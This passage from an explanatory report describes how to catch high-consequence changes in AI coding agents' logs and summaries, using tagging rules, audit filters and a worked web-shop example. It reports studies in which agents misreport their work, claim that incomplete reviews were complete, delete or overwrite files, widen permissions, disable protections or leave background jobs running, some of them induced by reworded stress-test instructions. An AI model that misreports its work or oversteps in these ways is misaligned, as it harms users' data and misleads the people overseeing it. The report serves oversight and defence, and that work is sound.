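The larger reason is that a similarity score reflects the bulk of a change. Suppose a diff contains 990 words about a library upgrade and 10 about backup retention, and each text is represented by its word counts for those two subjects. A description that mentions only the upgrade has a cosine of 0.9999 with the diff, while one that divides its words equally between the two has a cosine of 0.71. The description that omits backup retention therefore scores higher. CodeBERT doesn't count words this way, but it reduces the whole diff to one list of numbers, which a single line among a thousand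 is unlikely to change much.

A score of 0.936 is also less impressive given that even the lowest score for an agent's description was 0.72. Ogenrwot and Businge report no scores for descriptions paired with the wrong diff, which would show how much of the similarity comes from both texts being about software. Gong and colleagues tried using a different embedding model to detect mismatches. It flagged 60% of all pull requests, and only 8% of its flags were correct in the check against human judgments.

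The merge figures hint that reviewers may often miss omissions. Projects accepted 28.3% of the seriously mismatched pull requests and 80.0% of the others. For GitHub Copilot, whose mismatches were mostly claims of changes that didn't exist, they accepted 3.4% of the mismatched pull requests and 59.4% of the others. For Cursor, whose mismatches were mostly omissions, the rates were 67.7% and 73.3%, a difference that could easily be chance. A reviewer can check a false claim by looking for the change it describes, but an omission gives them nothing to look for. However, only 31 of Cursor's pull requests were seriously mismatched, and agents differ in many other ways, so these figures justify a proper test but not a conclusion.

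### Reports agents write about their own work

An agent's closing report covers more than a pull request description does, including the commands the agent ran, the checks it made and the results it observed. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) compared the claims in 435 such reports from real programming sessions with the session records. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of the reports (37%).

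They also analysed 339 faulty claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong. In 69% of these, the agent had overstated what its work achieved. In some cases, information lost early in the process led to a false statement at the end. One agent ran a program that checks code for errors, but kept only the output lines containing the word "Checked". It then saw that the program had checked 236 files and reported "All clean." A later run found a formatting error. The filter could have removed any line that showed a problem.

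Yang and colleagues counted false claims in reports but not omissions. By their measure, the web shop's summary would have no faults, since every line is true. They warn that an evaluation that rewards only the absence of false claims favours omission. One of their agents reported adding a tooltip in seven places when one of the seven lacked it. A good correction would keep the other six and flag the missing one. Deleting the whole claim would also remove the error, but the reader would then learn nothing about any of the seven places.

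Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, measured omission in reviews of files, not in changes. They asked agents built on twelve models to review five collections of files, including a Terraform configuration, and to report how they had scoped the review. Each collection fitted within the models' input limits. The researchers checked the record of each run for which files the agent had opened, and counted a file as read if even one distinctive line from it had reached the agent.

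By that lenient standard, agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. They explicitly claimed that 52.8% of these incomplete reviews were complete, didn't mention the gap in another 27.5%, and admitted it in only about one in five.

Each collection also contained between one and four planted defects. The researchers recorded whether the final report named them:

| What the report said about coverage | Planted defects missed |
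|---|---|
| The agent had opened every file | 32.4% |
| Incomplete, gap not mentioned | 42.0% |
| Incomplete, but claimed to be complete | 58.2% |
| Incomplete, and admitted it | 76.8% |

The agents that admitted a gap missed the most defects, so admitting a gap was not a sign of thorough work. Their readers did know that something might be missing. Readers who were falsely told that a report was complete had no such warning, even though the report had missed more than half of the defects.

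In the side check most relevant to change summaries, the agent had received every line needed to recognise a defect, and its report named the defect 83.2% of the time and omitted it the other 16.8%. Smyth and colleagues had confirmed beforehand that a model reviewing only the relevant files reported every one of these defects, so the surrounding material seems to have made a difference. The 16.8% doesn't separate defects the agent failed to recognise from those it recognised but didn't mention.

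These rates probably overstate the problem for ordinary tasks, because the researchers made the collections demanding, partly because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour. They also tested only five scenarios. On the other hand, the agents had to find only a handful of defects in a collection they could read in full, which is easier than summarizing 12,000 change records.

Dividing the work among several agents helped only with coverage. In a further 1,200 runs, Smyth and colleagues either required or prohibited subagents, which do part of the work and report back to a main agent. Requiring them increased the share of runs in which some agent had opened every file. But when a review with subagents was still incomplete, the final report failed to disclose this in 83% to 100% of runs, depending on the model. A main agent that relies on its subagents' reports can easily repeat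 their omissions in its own.

### How evaluations score log summaries

To prevent such losses, a developer needs a score that gets worse when a summary omits something important, but research on logs has concentrated on other tasks. In *LLM4Log*, Ma, Yang and Chen (2026) reviewed 145 papers that apply language models to logs. About two-thirds of the work was on detecting anomalies and converting raw log lines into structured fields, and most of the papers on summarization were recent. They observe that the events most useful for a diagnosis are often rare or buried in background messages, and they stress that text written for operators must be faithful to the evidence.

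Word overlap, a long-standing way to score summaries, is poorly suited to detecting when a summary omits a rare, high-consequence change. An evaluator calculates what share of the words in a human-written reference summary also appear in the machine's version. Suppose the reference for the web shop has 200 words, including the sentence "Deleted the last weekly database snapshot." A machine summary that copies everything except that sentence scores at least 97%. Another that reports the deletion but replaces twenty other words scores about 90%, so the summary with the dangerous omission ranks higher. A weighted loss, which counts each omitted change according to the harm that could follow, would reverse the ranking.

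Word overlap is no better at the level of a single sentence. Take the reference "Cut backup retention from 35 days to 1 day."

| Machine's version | Words shared with the reference | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| Raised backup retention from 1 day to 35 days. | 8 of 9 | No |
| Daily backups now expire after 24 hours. | 0 of 9 | Yes |

Counting pairs of neighbouring words reduces the first score to 4 out of 8, which is still above zero. Measuring similarity of meaning penalizes paraphrase less, but it has the weakness already seen in pull requests and film reviews.

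Researchers can also ask users about the summaries they read. *From Logs to Lessons*, by Ekström, Rhedin Stam and colleagues, describes a study at Volvo Cars in which eight engineers traced the causes of real test failures. In half of the sessions, they had log summaries from a tool based on GPT-4o. With the summaries, the engineers felt less frustrated and said the summaries helped them focus, but mental effort and time pressure increased. They also wanted to be able to adjust a summary as their understanding grew. The study covered workload, satisfaction and working habits, and a summary could do well on all three while leaving out a message that the engineer never learned about.

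The tool's logs can exceed a gigabyte, so it splits each one into parts, has the model summarize each part, and then has it merge the summaries. The merging prompt includes an instruction to find the points that the partial summaries have in common, which "will be the backbone of the final summary", and a note that information unique to one part "could be important details". Emphasizing common points makes sense for debugging, because a fault often produces the same message repeatedly. In the published example, the same connection error appears 32 times in two sessions.

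The same prompts would work badly on the web shop's log. A one-off change appears in only one part, so it starts out as a detail. The prompts for the separate parts also include an instruction to point out "important errors", but none of the shop's three high-consequence changes was an error in that sense, because the provider carried out all three exactly as the agent had requested.

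## Deciding which changes must always be named

The web shop's three changes are dangerous because of facts about the shop, such as which account its release scripts use and how many copies of its database exist. Someone who knows those facts has to decide in advance which kinds of change are mandatory entries, which a summary must name individually whatever its length limit.

It is better to write this list before choosing any software, because a list written afterwards tends to reflect what the software detects. The shop's owner could start with whatever would be hardest to replace, such as the order history, and ask which actions could destroy it, expose it or make it unavailable. Each item should be a kind of change, such as "delete a database snapshot", because nobody can list the individual changes before the agent makes them.

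### Five tests of consequence

Five questions help to decide whether a kind of change belongs on the list:

- Can someone undo it, and at what cost?
- How far does it reach?
- How long does it last?
- Does it remove a means of recovery or detection?
- Did the person who set the task ask for it?

Undoing a change doesn't always undo its consequences. An administrator can revoke the owner role in a minute, but can't take back what someone did with it in the meantime. Restoring backup retention to 35 days is just as quick, but by then the provider may have deleted the older copies, and the shop would need about five weeks to build up a full set. Zhong and colleagues could judge how recoverable the harm was in some of their public damage reports. The harm was easy to repair in 31% of these, took substantial effort to repair in 29%, and was partly or wholly beyond repair in 40%.

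Reach means the people, services and files a change could affect. The agent's project folder is a convenient first boundary, since 42% of the damage in those reports was outside it. But the other 58% was inside, so a change isn't safe just because the agent stayed in its folder.

Duration distinguishes an access key that expires in an hour from one that works until somebody revokes it. It also covers changes that keep having effects after the task ends, such as adding a scheduled script.

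A change that removes a means of recovery or detection may do no immediate damage. Deleting the last weekly snapshot loses no orders, but it makes later mistakes harder to recover from, and switching off an audit log makes them harder to find. Such changes belong on the list even when the answers to the other questions are reassuring.

A requested change can do as much harm as an unrequested one. The summary should name a deletion even if the user requested it, because the agent may have deleted the wrong thing. An unrequested deletion should be more prominent, because the reader doesn't already expect it. A change should count as requested only if the user named both the object and the effect. "Free up some disk space" is not a request to delete the last weekly snapshot, though an agent could easily treat it as one.

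Adding up the answers to get a score would be a mistake, because duration and the lack of a request matter only when a change could do harm. The new login banner on the shop's servers, for example, is harmless, even though nobody asked for it and it lasts until somebody changes it.

### The web shop's list

Most of the changes that meet these tests fall into three groups. Privilege covers new roles and keys, public sharing and wider file permissions. Deletion covers data, snapshots, backups and logs, and it should include overwriting, which also destroys the old content. Configuration covers disabled protections, retention periods, network exposure and values that many services read.

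In the table below, a critical change could make the shop permanently lose important data or control of its systems. A high-severity change is hard to repair or hides other changes, and a medium one is easy to repair once someone knows about it. These ratings are judgements about one invented shop and don't come from a published scale.

| Group | Change | Severity | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
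| Privilege | Deployment account becomes owner (web shop) | Critical | Anyone with its key controls the whole project |
| Privilege | Public link to a folder of customer invoices | Critical | Nobody can recall copies that strangers have made |
| Privilege | Permanent new access key for an existing account | High | It works until somebody revokes it |
| Privilege | All users of one server can edit the project files | Medium | It is easy to reverse and affects one server |
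| Deletion | Last weekly database snapshot (web shop) | Critical | It was a means of recovery |
| Deletion | Product photos overwritten, with a recent backup | High | Restoring them takes hours |
| Deletion | Last month's audit log | High | Its loss hides other changes |
| Deletion | Package cache | Not listed | The system rebuilds it |
| Configuration | Backup retention cut from 35 days to 1 (web shop) | Critical | Damage found after two days is permanent |
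| Configuration | Customer database opened to the internet | Critical | Strangers may copy the data |
| Configuration | Audit logging switched off | High | Later changes leave no record |
| Configuration | Shorter timeout in a file that 40 services read | High | All 40 could fail at once |
| Configuration | New script that runs at every login | Medium | It keeps acting after the task ends |
| Configuration | New login banner | Not listed | It can do no real harm |

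Only three of the 12,000 records meet the conditions for a mandatory entry. "Deletion" is too broad to be an item on the list, because an upgrade can delete thousands of files from the package cache, and a summary that had to name each one would again make the snapshot's deletion hard to find. Some ratings also depend on circumstances, so deleting the snapshot would matter much less if the shop had a newer one.

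### Checking the list against a catalogue of attacks

An owner who writes the list from scratch will forget things. They can find gaps by comparing it with ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods maintained by MITRE, an American non-profit. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the version released in April 2026 contains 222 techniques for use against organisations' computer systems. Three long-standing entries closely match the shop's three changes.

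MITRE's *Account Manipulation* (2017) corresponds to the privilege group. It describes a technique of changing accounts, which can increase an attacker's power if the change adds roles or permissions. MITRE divides the technique into seven kinds, including new cloud roles, cloud credentials and login keys. Two others, permission to use someone else's mailbox and registration of a new device, are missing from the web shop's table and would be sensible additions.

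MITRE's *Inhibit System Recovery* covers deleting snapshots, database backups and machine images, and disabling backup policies. It also shows that attackers can destroy copies by changing a setting. The Ryuk ransomware, for example, forced Windows to delete its "shadow copies", which are snapshots of a disk, by reducing the storage reserved for them. Cutting the shop's backup retention works in much the same way.

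The third entry, Impair Defenses, covered disabling protections and logs. D3 Security's *MITRE ATT&CK v19 Drops April 28* reports that the April release merged it with two of its subdivisions into a technique called Disable or Modify Tools. The new technique's subdivision on cloud logs, described in MITRE's *Disable or Modify Tools*, includes switching off CloudTrail. An older copy of MITRE's *Impair Defenses* lists "StopLogging" and "DeleteTrail" as the events to watch for. "StopLogging" differs by only one verb from the harmless "StartLogging" in AWS's example record.

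ATT&CK is less helpful with accidents, because it describes what attackers do. Many entries involve an account that the attacker controls, whereas the new owner role went to the shop's own deployment account. MITRE's *Account Manipulation* gives the example of an attacker attaching a wider access policy to an account they have taken over. An agent trying to get past a permission error might attach the same policy, and the record would look nearly identical. A security team looking for intruders could reasonably dismiss the change once they recognised the account, but the person accepting the agent's work still needs to know about it.

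Other accidents, such as a timeout set slightly too short for 40 services, would be of little use to an attacker, so the owner has to find them by asking which values many services share. ATT&CK's entry on system recovery also gives no severity. It lists deleted snapshots in general, and only someone at the shop can know that this snapshot was the last weekly one.

### Harm from harmless requests

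Experiments with agents are a better guide to accidents. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (Jones, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that operate a computer through its screen. It started with 66 harmless tasks from a standard benchmark. For each task, a language model proposed plausible harms and reworded the instruction slightly to make them more likely. Other models checked that the new instruction was realistic and did not ask for the harm. An agent then carried out the new instruction. If nothing went wrong, the system reworded the instruction and tried again, up to ten times.

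One reworded instruction asked an agent built on Claude Opus 4.5 to merge two spreadsheets into a new file and then "clean up the Desktop". The agent deleted the original spreadsheets. In another case, the user complained of access problems and wanted to be able to edit every file in a folder. An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 opened the files to every user of the machine.

Jones and colleagues used a language model to sort the successful rewordings into clusters. For Haiku there were 437, and these were some of the main clusters:

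| What the agent did | Share of 437 |
|---|---|
| Deleted files or reset folders while tidying up | 22.9% |
| Set up background jobs or start-up scripts that outlasted the task | 17.6% |
| Shared files or widened permissions too broadly | 9.4% |
| Lost, moved or duplicated files while copying or synchronising | 9.4% |
| Installed software or changed system-wide settings | 7.8% |
| Overwrote the user's original files | 4.8% |
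| Disabled protections so that work could run without interruption | 2.7% |

The protections in the last row included automatic file recovery, backups and a browser-style sandbox, which restricts what a program can access. Of the 87 rewordings for Opus, tidying up was again the largest cluster at 35.6%, followed by risky system-wide configuration changes at 12.6%.

These percentages are a poor guide to how often such harm occurs in normal use, because the system kept rewording instructions until harm appeared. Between 69% and 86% of the successes took more than one attempt. The system also chose which harms to aim for, using a prepared set of templates, so the clusters partly reflect those choices. When people checked a sample of the harms it had detected, they confirmed 79.5%. The clusters are still useful as a checklist, because someone thinking only of roles, backups and retention might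 well leave out start-up scripts.

The study also shows why the list shouldn't depend on how risky a request sounds. Jones and colleagues first ran the original tasks five times each, and the Haiku results include only tasks that caused no harm in those runs. Changing a few words in these tasks was enough to cause harm. When the researchers repeated 152 of the harmful cases five times each, harm occurred in 57.6% of the runs, so the same request can lead to a dangerous change in one run and a safe change in another.

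The study deliberately excluded plain mistakes, such as clicking "Delete" instead of "Save". A list of mandatory entries has to cover them too, because the user's loss is the same whether or not the agent intended it. In one report that Zhong and colleagues collected, an agent tried to delete a file named "~" but deleted the user's whole home folder, which that character also stands for on Linux and macOS.

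### What people refuse and what goes wrong

The people who work with agents are another source for the list. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 others, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. Nearly all (98.1%) were more willing to grant read-only access than other permissions. Their firmest refusals were these:

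| Permission | Would never grant it |
|---|---|
| Access to sensitive data | 61.7% |
| Access to email or other personal information | 58.9% |
| Full administrator rights on the machine | 56.1% |
| Deletion | 23.4% |

Of the participants, 69.2% also said they were less likely to allow file deletion than other actions, and 67.3% were less likely to allow a request that didn't fit the task. Salerno and colleagues conclude that practitioners also consider whether they could reverse an action, and they recommend that permission requests show this. These answers support the tests of whether a change can be undone and whether anyone asked for it. The participants were volunteers, though, and may have had stronger views on permissions than most users.

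The pattern is different in the damage reports that Zhong and colleagues classified, where 17% of cases were leaked secrets, 39% were deletions, and 44% were harmful writes. In some of those writes, agents replaced source code with placeholders or cut files to zero bytes. An owner who relied only on the survey's refusals might list deletion but forget overwriting, which a log may record as an ordinary modification.

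This doesn't prove that people worry about the wrong things, since a single leaked password can do more harm than a dozen overwritten files. Leaks may be less common in the reports partly because people refuse access to sensitive data. Leaks are also harder to notice, so a collection of public complaints will miss many of them.

In the survey, 33.6% of respondents said they had become less careful with permission requests over time, and 20.6% said they approved them by default. Most (81.3%) said they would be more willing to grant access with clear boundaries, but an agent can do serious damage within its boundaries. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it also changed others.

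The most common refusal is of access to sensitive data. Reading data usually changes nothing, so it leaves no change record. An owner who wants to know about it needs a separate list of files whose reading the instruments should record. Refusing administrator rights on the machine would not have protected the web shop either, because the agent made all three high-consequence changes at the cloud provider, where it needed only the permissions of the cloud account it was using.

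## Tagging records by rule before summarization

The shop owner's list describes kinds of change in ordinary words, such as "delete a database snapshot", but a program needs a more exact description to find such a change among 12,000 records. A tagging rule is a fixed condition on the fields of a change record. When a record meets the condition, the program attaches a risk tag, which is a label such as "deletion" with a severity.

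Tagging should happen before a language model summarizes the records. What the summary includes depends on the length limit and everything else in the model's input, but a rule gives the same result for a record regardless of what other records are present.

Rules are also easy to test. The owner can keep a sample record for each item on the list and rerun the whole set after every edit to the rules. If a change has no tag, an auditor can read the rules to find out why, which isn't possible when a model omits a change. Rules also aren't vulnerable to instructions hidden in file names, which a model might follow. But none of this helps if the agent can edit the rules, so the owner should store them where the agent's account has no write access.

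### The parts of a rule

A complete rule has six parts:

- The event source is the service or program that wrote the record, such as the provider's database service.
- The action name is the exact name that source uses for the operation, such as "delete-snapshot".
- The object is the thing the action affected, such as one database or everything in a folder.
- The condition is a test on any other field, such as whether a new role is "owner".
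- The tag is the kind of risk: privilege, deletion or configuration.
- The severity is the owner's estimate of how much harm the change could do.

Many rules leave out some of these parts. A rule without an object applies to every object, which is safe but may tag many routine changes as high-consequence. A rule without an event source may match records from an unrelated service that uses the same action name.

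### Filters from a published benchmark

The Center for Internet Security (CIS), a non-profit, publishes the CIS AWS Foundations Benchmark, a list of recommended security settings for Amazon's cloud. Among other things, CIS recommends that customers filter their CloudTrail log for certain actions and set an alarm for them. These filters are simple, ready-made rules.

One of them covers the policies on S3, Amazon's file storage, which keeps files in containers called buckets. The security company Tenable reproduces it in *4.8 Ensure S3 bucket policy changes are monitored*. In simplified notation, it is:

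```
eventSource = s3.amazonaws.com
and eventName is any of
    PutBucketAcl          PutBucketPolicy
    PutBucketCors         PutBucketLifecycle
    PutBucketReplication  DeleteBucketPolicy
    DeleteBucketCors      DeleteBucketLifecycle
    DeleteBucketReplication
```

These nine actions change who can use a bucket, which websites can load its files, when Amazon automatically deletes old files, and where it keeps copies. The filter specifies an event source and action names but no object, condition or severity, so it matches a change to a bucket of product photos the same way as a change to a bucket of customer invoices.

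Each match adds one to a counter, and an alarm goes off if the counter reaches one within five minutes. The alarm is the same for one change or forty, and the counter doesn't hold the name of the bucket or the account. The alarm is enough to prompt someone to check the log, but a summarizer needs the matching record itself, so anyone who reuses these filters should tag each matching record instead of counting it.

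The filters for access policies and the audit trail also rely on lists of action names. The access-policy filter includes AttachGroupPolicy and DetachUserPolicy. The audit-trail filter includes StartLogging as well as StopLogging, so it would match the harmless record in AWS's example.

All three recommendations are still current. Tenable's *CIS Amazon Web Services Foundations v7.0.0 L1* (2026) lists them among the basic, "Level 1" items of version 7.0.0. However, automated checks may not reveal whether a customer has followed them. In October 2025, AWS (2025) announced that its security service could check accounts against version 5.0.0 with 40 automated controls. None of those controls covers the three filters. AWS lists the access-policy and audit-trail filters as a "manual check" in versions 3.0.0 and 5.0.0, and automates the checks for them only in versions 1.2.0 and 1.4.0.

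According to AWS's *Security Hub CSPM controls for Amazon CloudWatch*, the older automated check of the audit-trail filter fails unless the customer uses the exact filter that CIS prescribes, with no additional fields or terms. A customer who improves the filter by adding a newer action will therefore fail the check. It would be simpler to keep the official filter for compliance and write separate rules for tagging.

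The benchmark is also too narrow to be the shop's whole rule set. Counting the stricter items in Tenable's *CIS Amazon Web Services Foundations v7.0.0 L2* (2026), version 7.0.0 has 15 recommendations for monitoring particular events. They cover sign-ins, permissions, encryption keys, networks and logging, but not database snapshots or backup retention. If the shop used Amazon's cloud, these filters could catch the new owner role but would miss the other two high-consequence changes.

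### Linux audit keys and Sigma levels

On Linux, an administrator can choose which requests to the kernel the audit system records, and attach a label called a key to the records. Widely used rule sets have the key "perm_mod" for permission changes and "delete" for deletions. A typical deletion rule is:

```
-a always,exit -F arch=b64
   -S unlink,unlinkat,rename,renameat
   -F auid>=1000 -F auid!=unset -k delete
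```

The second line lists four system calls that remove or rename a file. In the third, "auid" is the number of the user who originally logged in, which stays the same if that person switches to the administrator's account. The two conditions restrict the rule to people's accounts, excluding background services. An administrator can later retrieve every record with the key "delete".

This rule suits a server on which people type commands but works less well for an agent. Ubuntu's package manager unpacks each file under a temporary name and then renames it into place, so the rule could give all 11,400 of the shop's package files the key "delete". If a background service started the agent, the process may have no login number, and the rule would ignore everything the agent deleted. The rule also misses a program that overwrites a file in place, because overwriting uses none of the four calls.

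A missed match is more serious in Linux auditing than in a cloud audit log because the Linux rule determines whether the kernel writes a record at all. An action that matches no rule may leave nothing to examine later.

Sigma is an open format for rules that apply to logs after a system has written them. Conversion tools translate a Sigma rule into the query languages of different log systems, so the same rule can work in several. If the shop kept its database on Amazon's cloud, its owner could write this rule for snapshots:

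```
title: Database snapshot deleted
logsource:
    product: aws
    service: cloudtrail
detection:
    selection:
        eventSource: rds.amazonaws.com
        eventName:
            - DeleteDBSnapshot
            - DeleteDBClusterSnapshot
    condition: selection
falsepositives:
    - Scheduled removal of old snapshots
level: high
```

The entry under "falsepositives" is a note for people and has no effect on matching. The level can be informational, low, medium, high or critical. People who write shared rules set the level without knowing who will use them, so the owner should replace it where necessary. In the shop's list, the loss of its last weekly snapshot is rated critical.

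| Part of the rule | CIS storage filter | Linux deletion rule | Sigma snapshot rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event source | S3 | Linux kernel | Amazon's database service |
| Action | Nine names | Four system calls | Two names |
| Object | Any bucket | Any file | Any snapshot |
| Condition | None | A person's login | None |
| Tag | Name of a counter | Key | Title |
| Severity | None | None | High |

### Running a rule set by hand

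These rules cover part of the web shop's list, with simplified action names. The program applies the five risk rules first, and a record can get several tags. It then tries the two routine rules only on records that have no tags.

```
P1  source = cloud-access, action = grant-role,
    new role is owner or administrator
        -> privilege, critical
D1  source = cloud-database, action = delete-snapshot
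        -> deletion, critical
D2  source = server-files, action = delete or rename,
    object is in the log folder
        -> deletion, high
C1  source = cloud-database, action = change-setting,
    object = backup-retention
        -> configuration, critical
C2  source = server-files, action = write,
    object is in the folder of login scripts
        -> configuration, medium

N1  source = server-files, action = write,
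    file is identical to the copy in its package
        -> routine
N2  action = restart-service or refresh-cache
        -> routine

anything else
        -> unrecognized
```

Suppose the new login banner is a small script that prints a greeting. The 12,000 records then divide up like this:

| Rule | Records | What they are |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | 1 | Owner role for the deployment account |
| D1 | 1 | Last weekly database snapshot |
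| D2 | 1 | Renamed log file (false flag) |
| C1 | 1 | Backup retention |
| C2 | 1 | Login banner (false flag) |
| N1 | 11,400 | Package files |
| N2 | 480 | Restarts and cache refreshes |
| None | 115 | Other one-off changes |

The rules catch all three high-consequence changes and raise two false flags. Two false flags are a small burden on the reader, although broader rules would raise more. D2 could leave out renaming, but then it would miss an agent that moved an audit log out of the way.

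C1 tags every change to the retention period because the record contains only the new value, which isn't enough to distinguish a cut from an increase. The rule therefore assigns the severity of the worse case. D1 has a similar limitation, since the record doesn't show whether the shop had another weekly snapshot.

N1 compares each file with the package it came from, which is stricter than accepting any file in a system folder. If the agent had edited one of those files by hand, N1 would not match and the edit would appear as unrecognized. A routine rule needs this precision because a wrong match hides a change.

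### How rules fail

The most predictable problem with tagging rules is that actions get added or renamed. AWS Lambda, for example, adds dates to some action names in CloudTrail, such as "AddPermission20150331v2", so a rule that requires exactly "AddPermission" never matches that record. *Scalable and Efficient Large-Scale Log Analysis with LLMs* (Gupta, Bhukar et al., 2025), a study of IBM's software support, describes how updates change the structure of logs and force engineers to keep revising their rules. A rule that stops matching gives no error, but the owner can notice by tracking how often each rule matches over several months and by looking for action names that have never appeared before.

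A wildcard is a symbol, usually an asterisk, that stands for many names at once. If an agent asks a storage service to delete "backups/\*", the record may contain only that expression, and a rule that requires "backups/orders-weekly" won't match. A rule that lists sensitive folders by name will also miss a permission that covers "\*", meaning every object. In these failures, the object field contains an asterisk or is empty. The field is also empty when CloudTrail drops an oversized request. A safer rule treats an asterisk or an empty field as a match for every object it could include.

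A different route to the same result is harder to notice. S3 has a setting called Block Public Access, which keeps a bucket private even if its policy would open it. If the policy was already permissive, an agent could expose the bucket by removing that setting, and the call for this isn't among the nine in the CIS filter. Rules for backups have the same weakness, since an agent can delete a snapshot, shorten its retention period, or destroy the encryption key that makes it readable. The log may look normal after such a change, so the owner has to compare the state of the system before and after the task. If a snapshot is missing and no record has a deletion tag, the rules don't cover the route that removed it.

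When an agent runs a script, the process record may show only that the script started. A rule that searches commands for "rm", the Linux command for deleting files, won't match "process started: cleanup.sh", even if the script deletes a whole folder. A process record with no records of what the process did is the warning sign. The owner should apply deletion rules to the file system's or cloud provider's records of the deletion itself, because those don't depend on how the agent gave the command.

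Keywords can also match harmless text. Gupta and colleagues note that "error" and "failure" often appear in log lines that don't report a problem. Similarly, an upgrade can install files called "delete-button.svg" or "backup-help.html", and searching whole records for "delete" and "backup" would flag both. These false matches show up as a burst of similar tags on one folder. Searching only the action field removes most of them.

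### Records that no rule recognizes

The rule set leaves 115 records unrecognized, and the owner has to decide how the summary should treat them. Treating every record without a risk tag as safe is the simplest default, but it hides any risky change that the rules miss. For example, if the provider renamed "delete-snapshot" to "remove-snapshot", D1 would stop matching, and the summary would group the lost snapshot with routine changes without alerting the reader.

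The opposite default is to flag every record that no rule covers. This is safe in principle, but it would add 115 flags to the five that the rules produce. The reader would again have to search for the three important changes among 120 items.

A separate label, "unrecognized", avoids both mistakes. The summary can report "115 changes of kinds the rules don't cover" and link to a list of them. If D1 stopped matching, the count would rise to 116, and "remove-snapshot" would appear in the list under its own name. Someone would still have to read the list, but it would get shorter as the owner wrote rules, because each kind of change, such as a corrected time zone, needs a decision only once.

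The tagging program should also record that it ran and which version of the rules it used. Otherwise a reader can't tell whether an untagged record matched no rule or the program crashed before reaching it.

### Rules compared with language models

A language model could classify each record instead, so nobody would have to list action names in advance. Gupta and colleagues compared the two approaches at sorting log messages from IBM's software products into six groups, such as errors, delays and plain information. The rules searched for keywords and phrases, as support engineers commonly do. The model was BERTOps, a small language model trained on logs.

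The measure was macro-recall, which is the share of each group's lines that a method finds, averaged over the groups. A rare group therefore counts as much as a common one.

| Method | Product 1 | Product 2 | Product 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword rules | 27% | 25% | 10% |
| Model with public examples only | 30% | 30% | 60% |
| Model with 20 to 30 added examples from the product | 72% | 86% | 81% |

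On a fourth product that the model had not seen in training, the rules reached 20%. The model reached 47% after training on a few examples from the other products and 66% after training on all the available examples.

The model clearly did better, but much of its advantage came from the added examples. In a second task, naming the type of fault, the rules beat the model on two of the three products when the model had only public examples. The tool also performed poorly on hardware and mainframe logs, which differed from its training data. A model therefore needs upkeep too, through labelled examples instead of edited rules.

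These results probably understate how well rules would work for the web shop. The study's log lines were free text, where programmers can describe the same fault in many ways. A cloud provider's audit log uses a fixed name for each action, so a rule for snapshot deletions only has to match "delete-snapshot".

To save time, the IBM tool also groups lines that differ only in their details. The model classifies one randomly chosen line from each group, and the tool copies the label to the others. This cut the time to classify 170,000 lines from about 50 minutes to 11 seconds. On one product, however, copying gave 3.2% of the lines a wrong label when the model would have labeled them correctly by reading each one. Gupta and colleagues consider this acceptable for diagnosing faults. For change records, the method could group "grant role viewer" with "grant role owner". If the model then classified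 only the viewer line, the owner line would get the same label and the owner grant would be hidden.

*Benchmarking Small Language Models and Small Reasoning Language Models on System Log Severity Classification* (Masri, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models small enough to run on a company's own machines. The models had to rate the severity of 9,355 Linux log entries from 0 (emergency) to 7 (debugging detail). The best accuracy was 33.6% without examples in the prompt and 56.0% with five fixed examples. When the prompt instead included the five most similar entries from a labelled collection, one model reached 95.6%, but another scored 0% because it wrote long explanations when the prompt asked for a single digit.

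The jump to 95.6% suggests the model was partly looking up answers. The labelled entries came from the same servers as the test entries, so the five most similar ones often revealed the right level. Masri and colleagues don't report how well a program would have done by copying the most common label among the five. If it had done nearly as well, the model would have added little to the labelled entries, which are in effect a large table of rules.

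Accuracy is also a poor measure here. At 95.6% accuracy, about 520 of the shop's 12,000 records would have the wrong level, and the three important ones could be among them. The best model also took 7.14 seconds per entry on a workstation with two professional graphics cards. At that rate, the whole log would take almost 24 hours.

The study's labels don't measure risk either. Programmers and administrators assign these levels mainly to show whether something has gone wrong, and Masri and colleagues call them noisy. The shop's three changes all succeeded, so their records would normally be labeled "informational", and even a model that predicted the levels perfectly would give no warning about them.

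Larger models would classify records better than these small ones, and a prompt could include a direct question about possible harm. It makes sense to run a model after the rules, on the 115 unrecognized records, which would take even the slow model in the benchmark only about 14 minutes. The model should be able to add tags but not remove them, so that a mistake wastes some of the reader's time but can't undo the tagging done by rule.

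### A test with 33 altered configurations

Rules work best when the important facts are in separate, typed fields. *AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) applies this idea to the agent's own configuration. Its format records what an agent has permission to do, including its tools and credentials, which actions need a person's approval, and whether it keeps logs. A program compares two versions of a file in this format and reports what changed.

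The test used 13 open-source agents described in the format, with up to three random alterations to each description, such as adding a tool, widening a permission, removing an approval step or switching off logging. This produced 33 altered configurations. The program detected every alteration and identified its type correctly.

Dutta and Moharir chose alterations that the format has fields for, which makes a perfect score less surprising. The test shows that the comparison works as designed, which is useful because a simple programming error could have made it skip a field. Even for alterations of this kind, 33 successes are statistically compatible with a miss rate of up to about 9%. The test did not cover changes that have no field, and Dutta and Moharir limit their claim accordingly.

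The format also depends on someone filling it in correctly, and it allows a field to be marked "unknown". If an agent's logging field changes from "on" to "unknown" in a new version, a reviewer should treat that as a possible loss of logging. A configuration file describes only what the agent is allowed to do. The web shop's agent needed no new permission for any of its three changes, so comparing its configuration before and after the upgrade would have shown no difference.

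Rating severity proved harder to automate than detection. Dutta and Moharir scored the 13 agents' overall risk with two formulas. The formulas ranked the agents in a similar order, with a correlation of 0.73, but gave the same severity label, out of five, in only 46% of cases. Dutta and Moharir conclude that people need to calibrate the labels.

The same caution applies to tests of the shop's rules. If the owner writes D1 and then tests it on a record that says "delete-snapshot", the test will pass, and it will keep passing after the provider renames the action. A better test would be to have someone who hasn't read the rules delete a snapshot on a spare copy of the system, by whatever route they like, and then check whether the resulting record has a tag.

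## Changes whose risk depends on values and context

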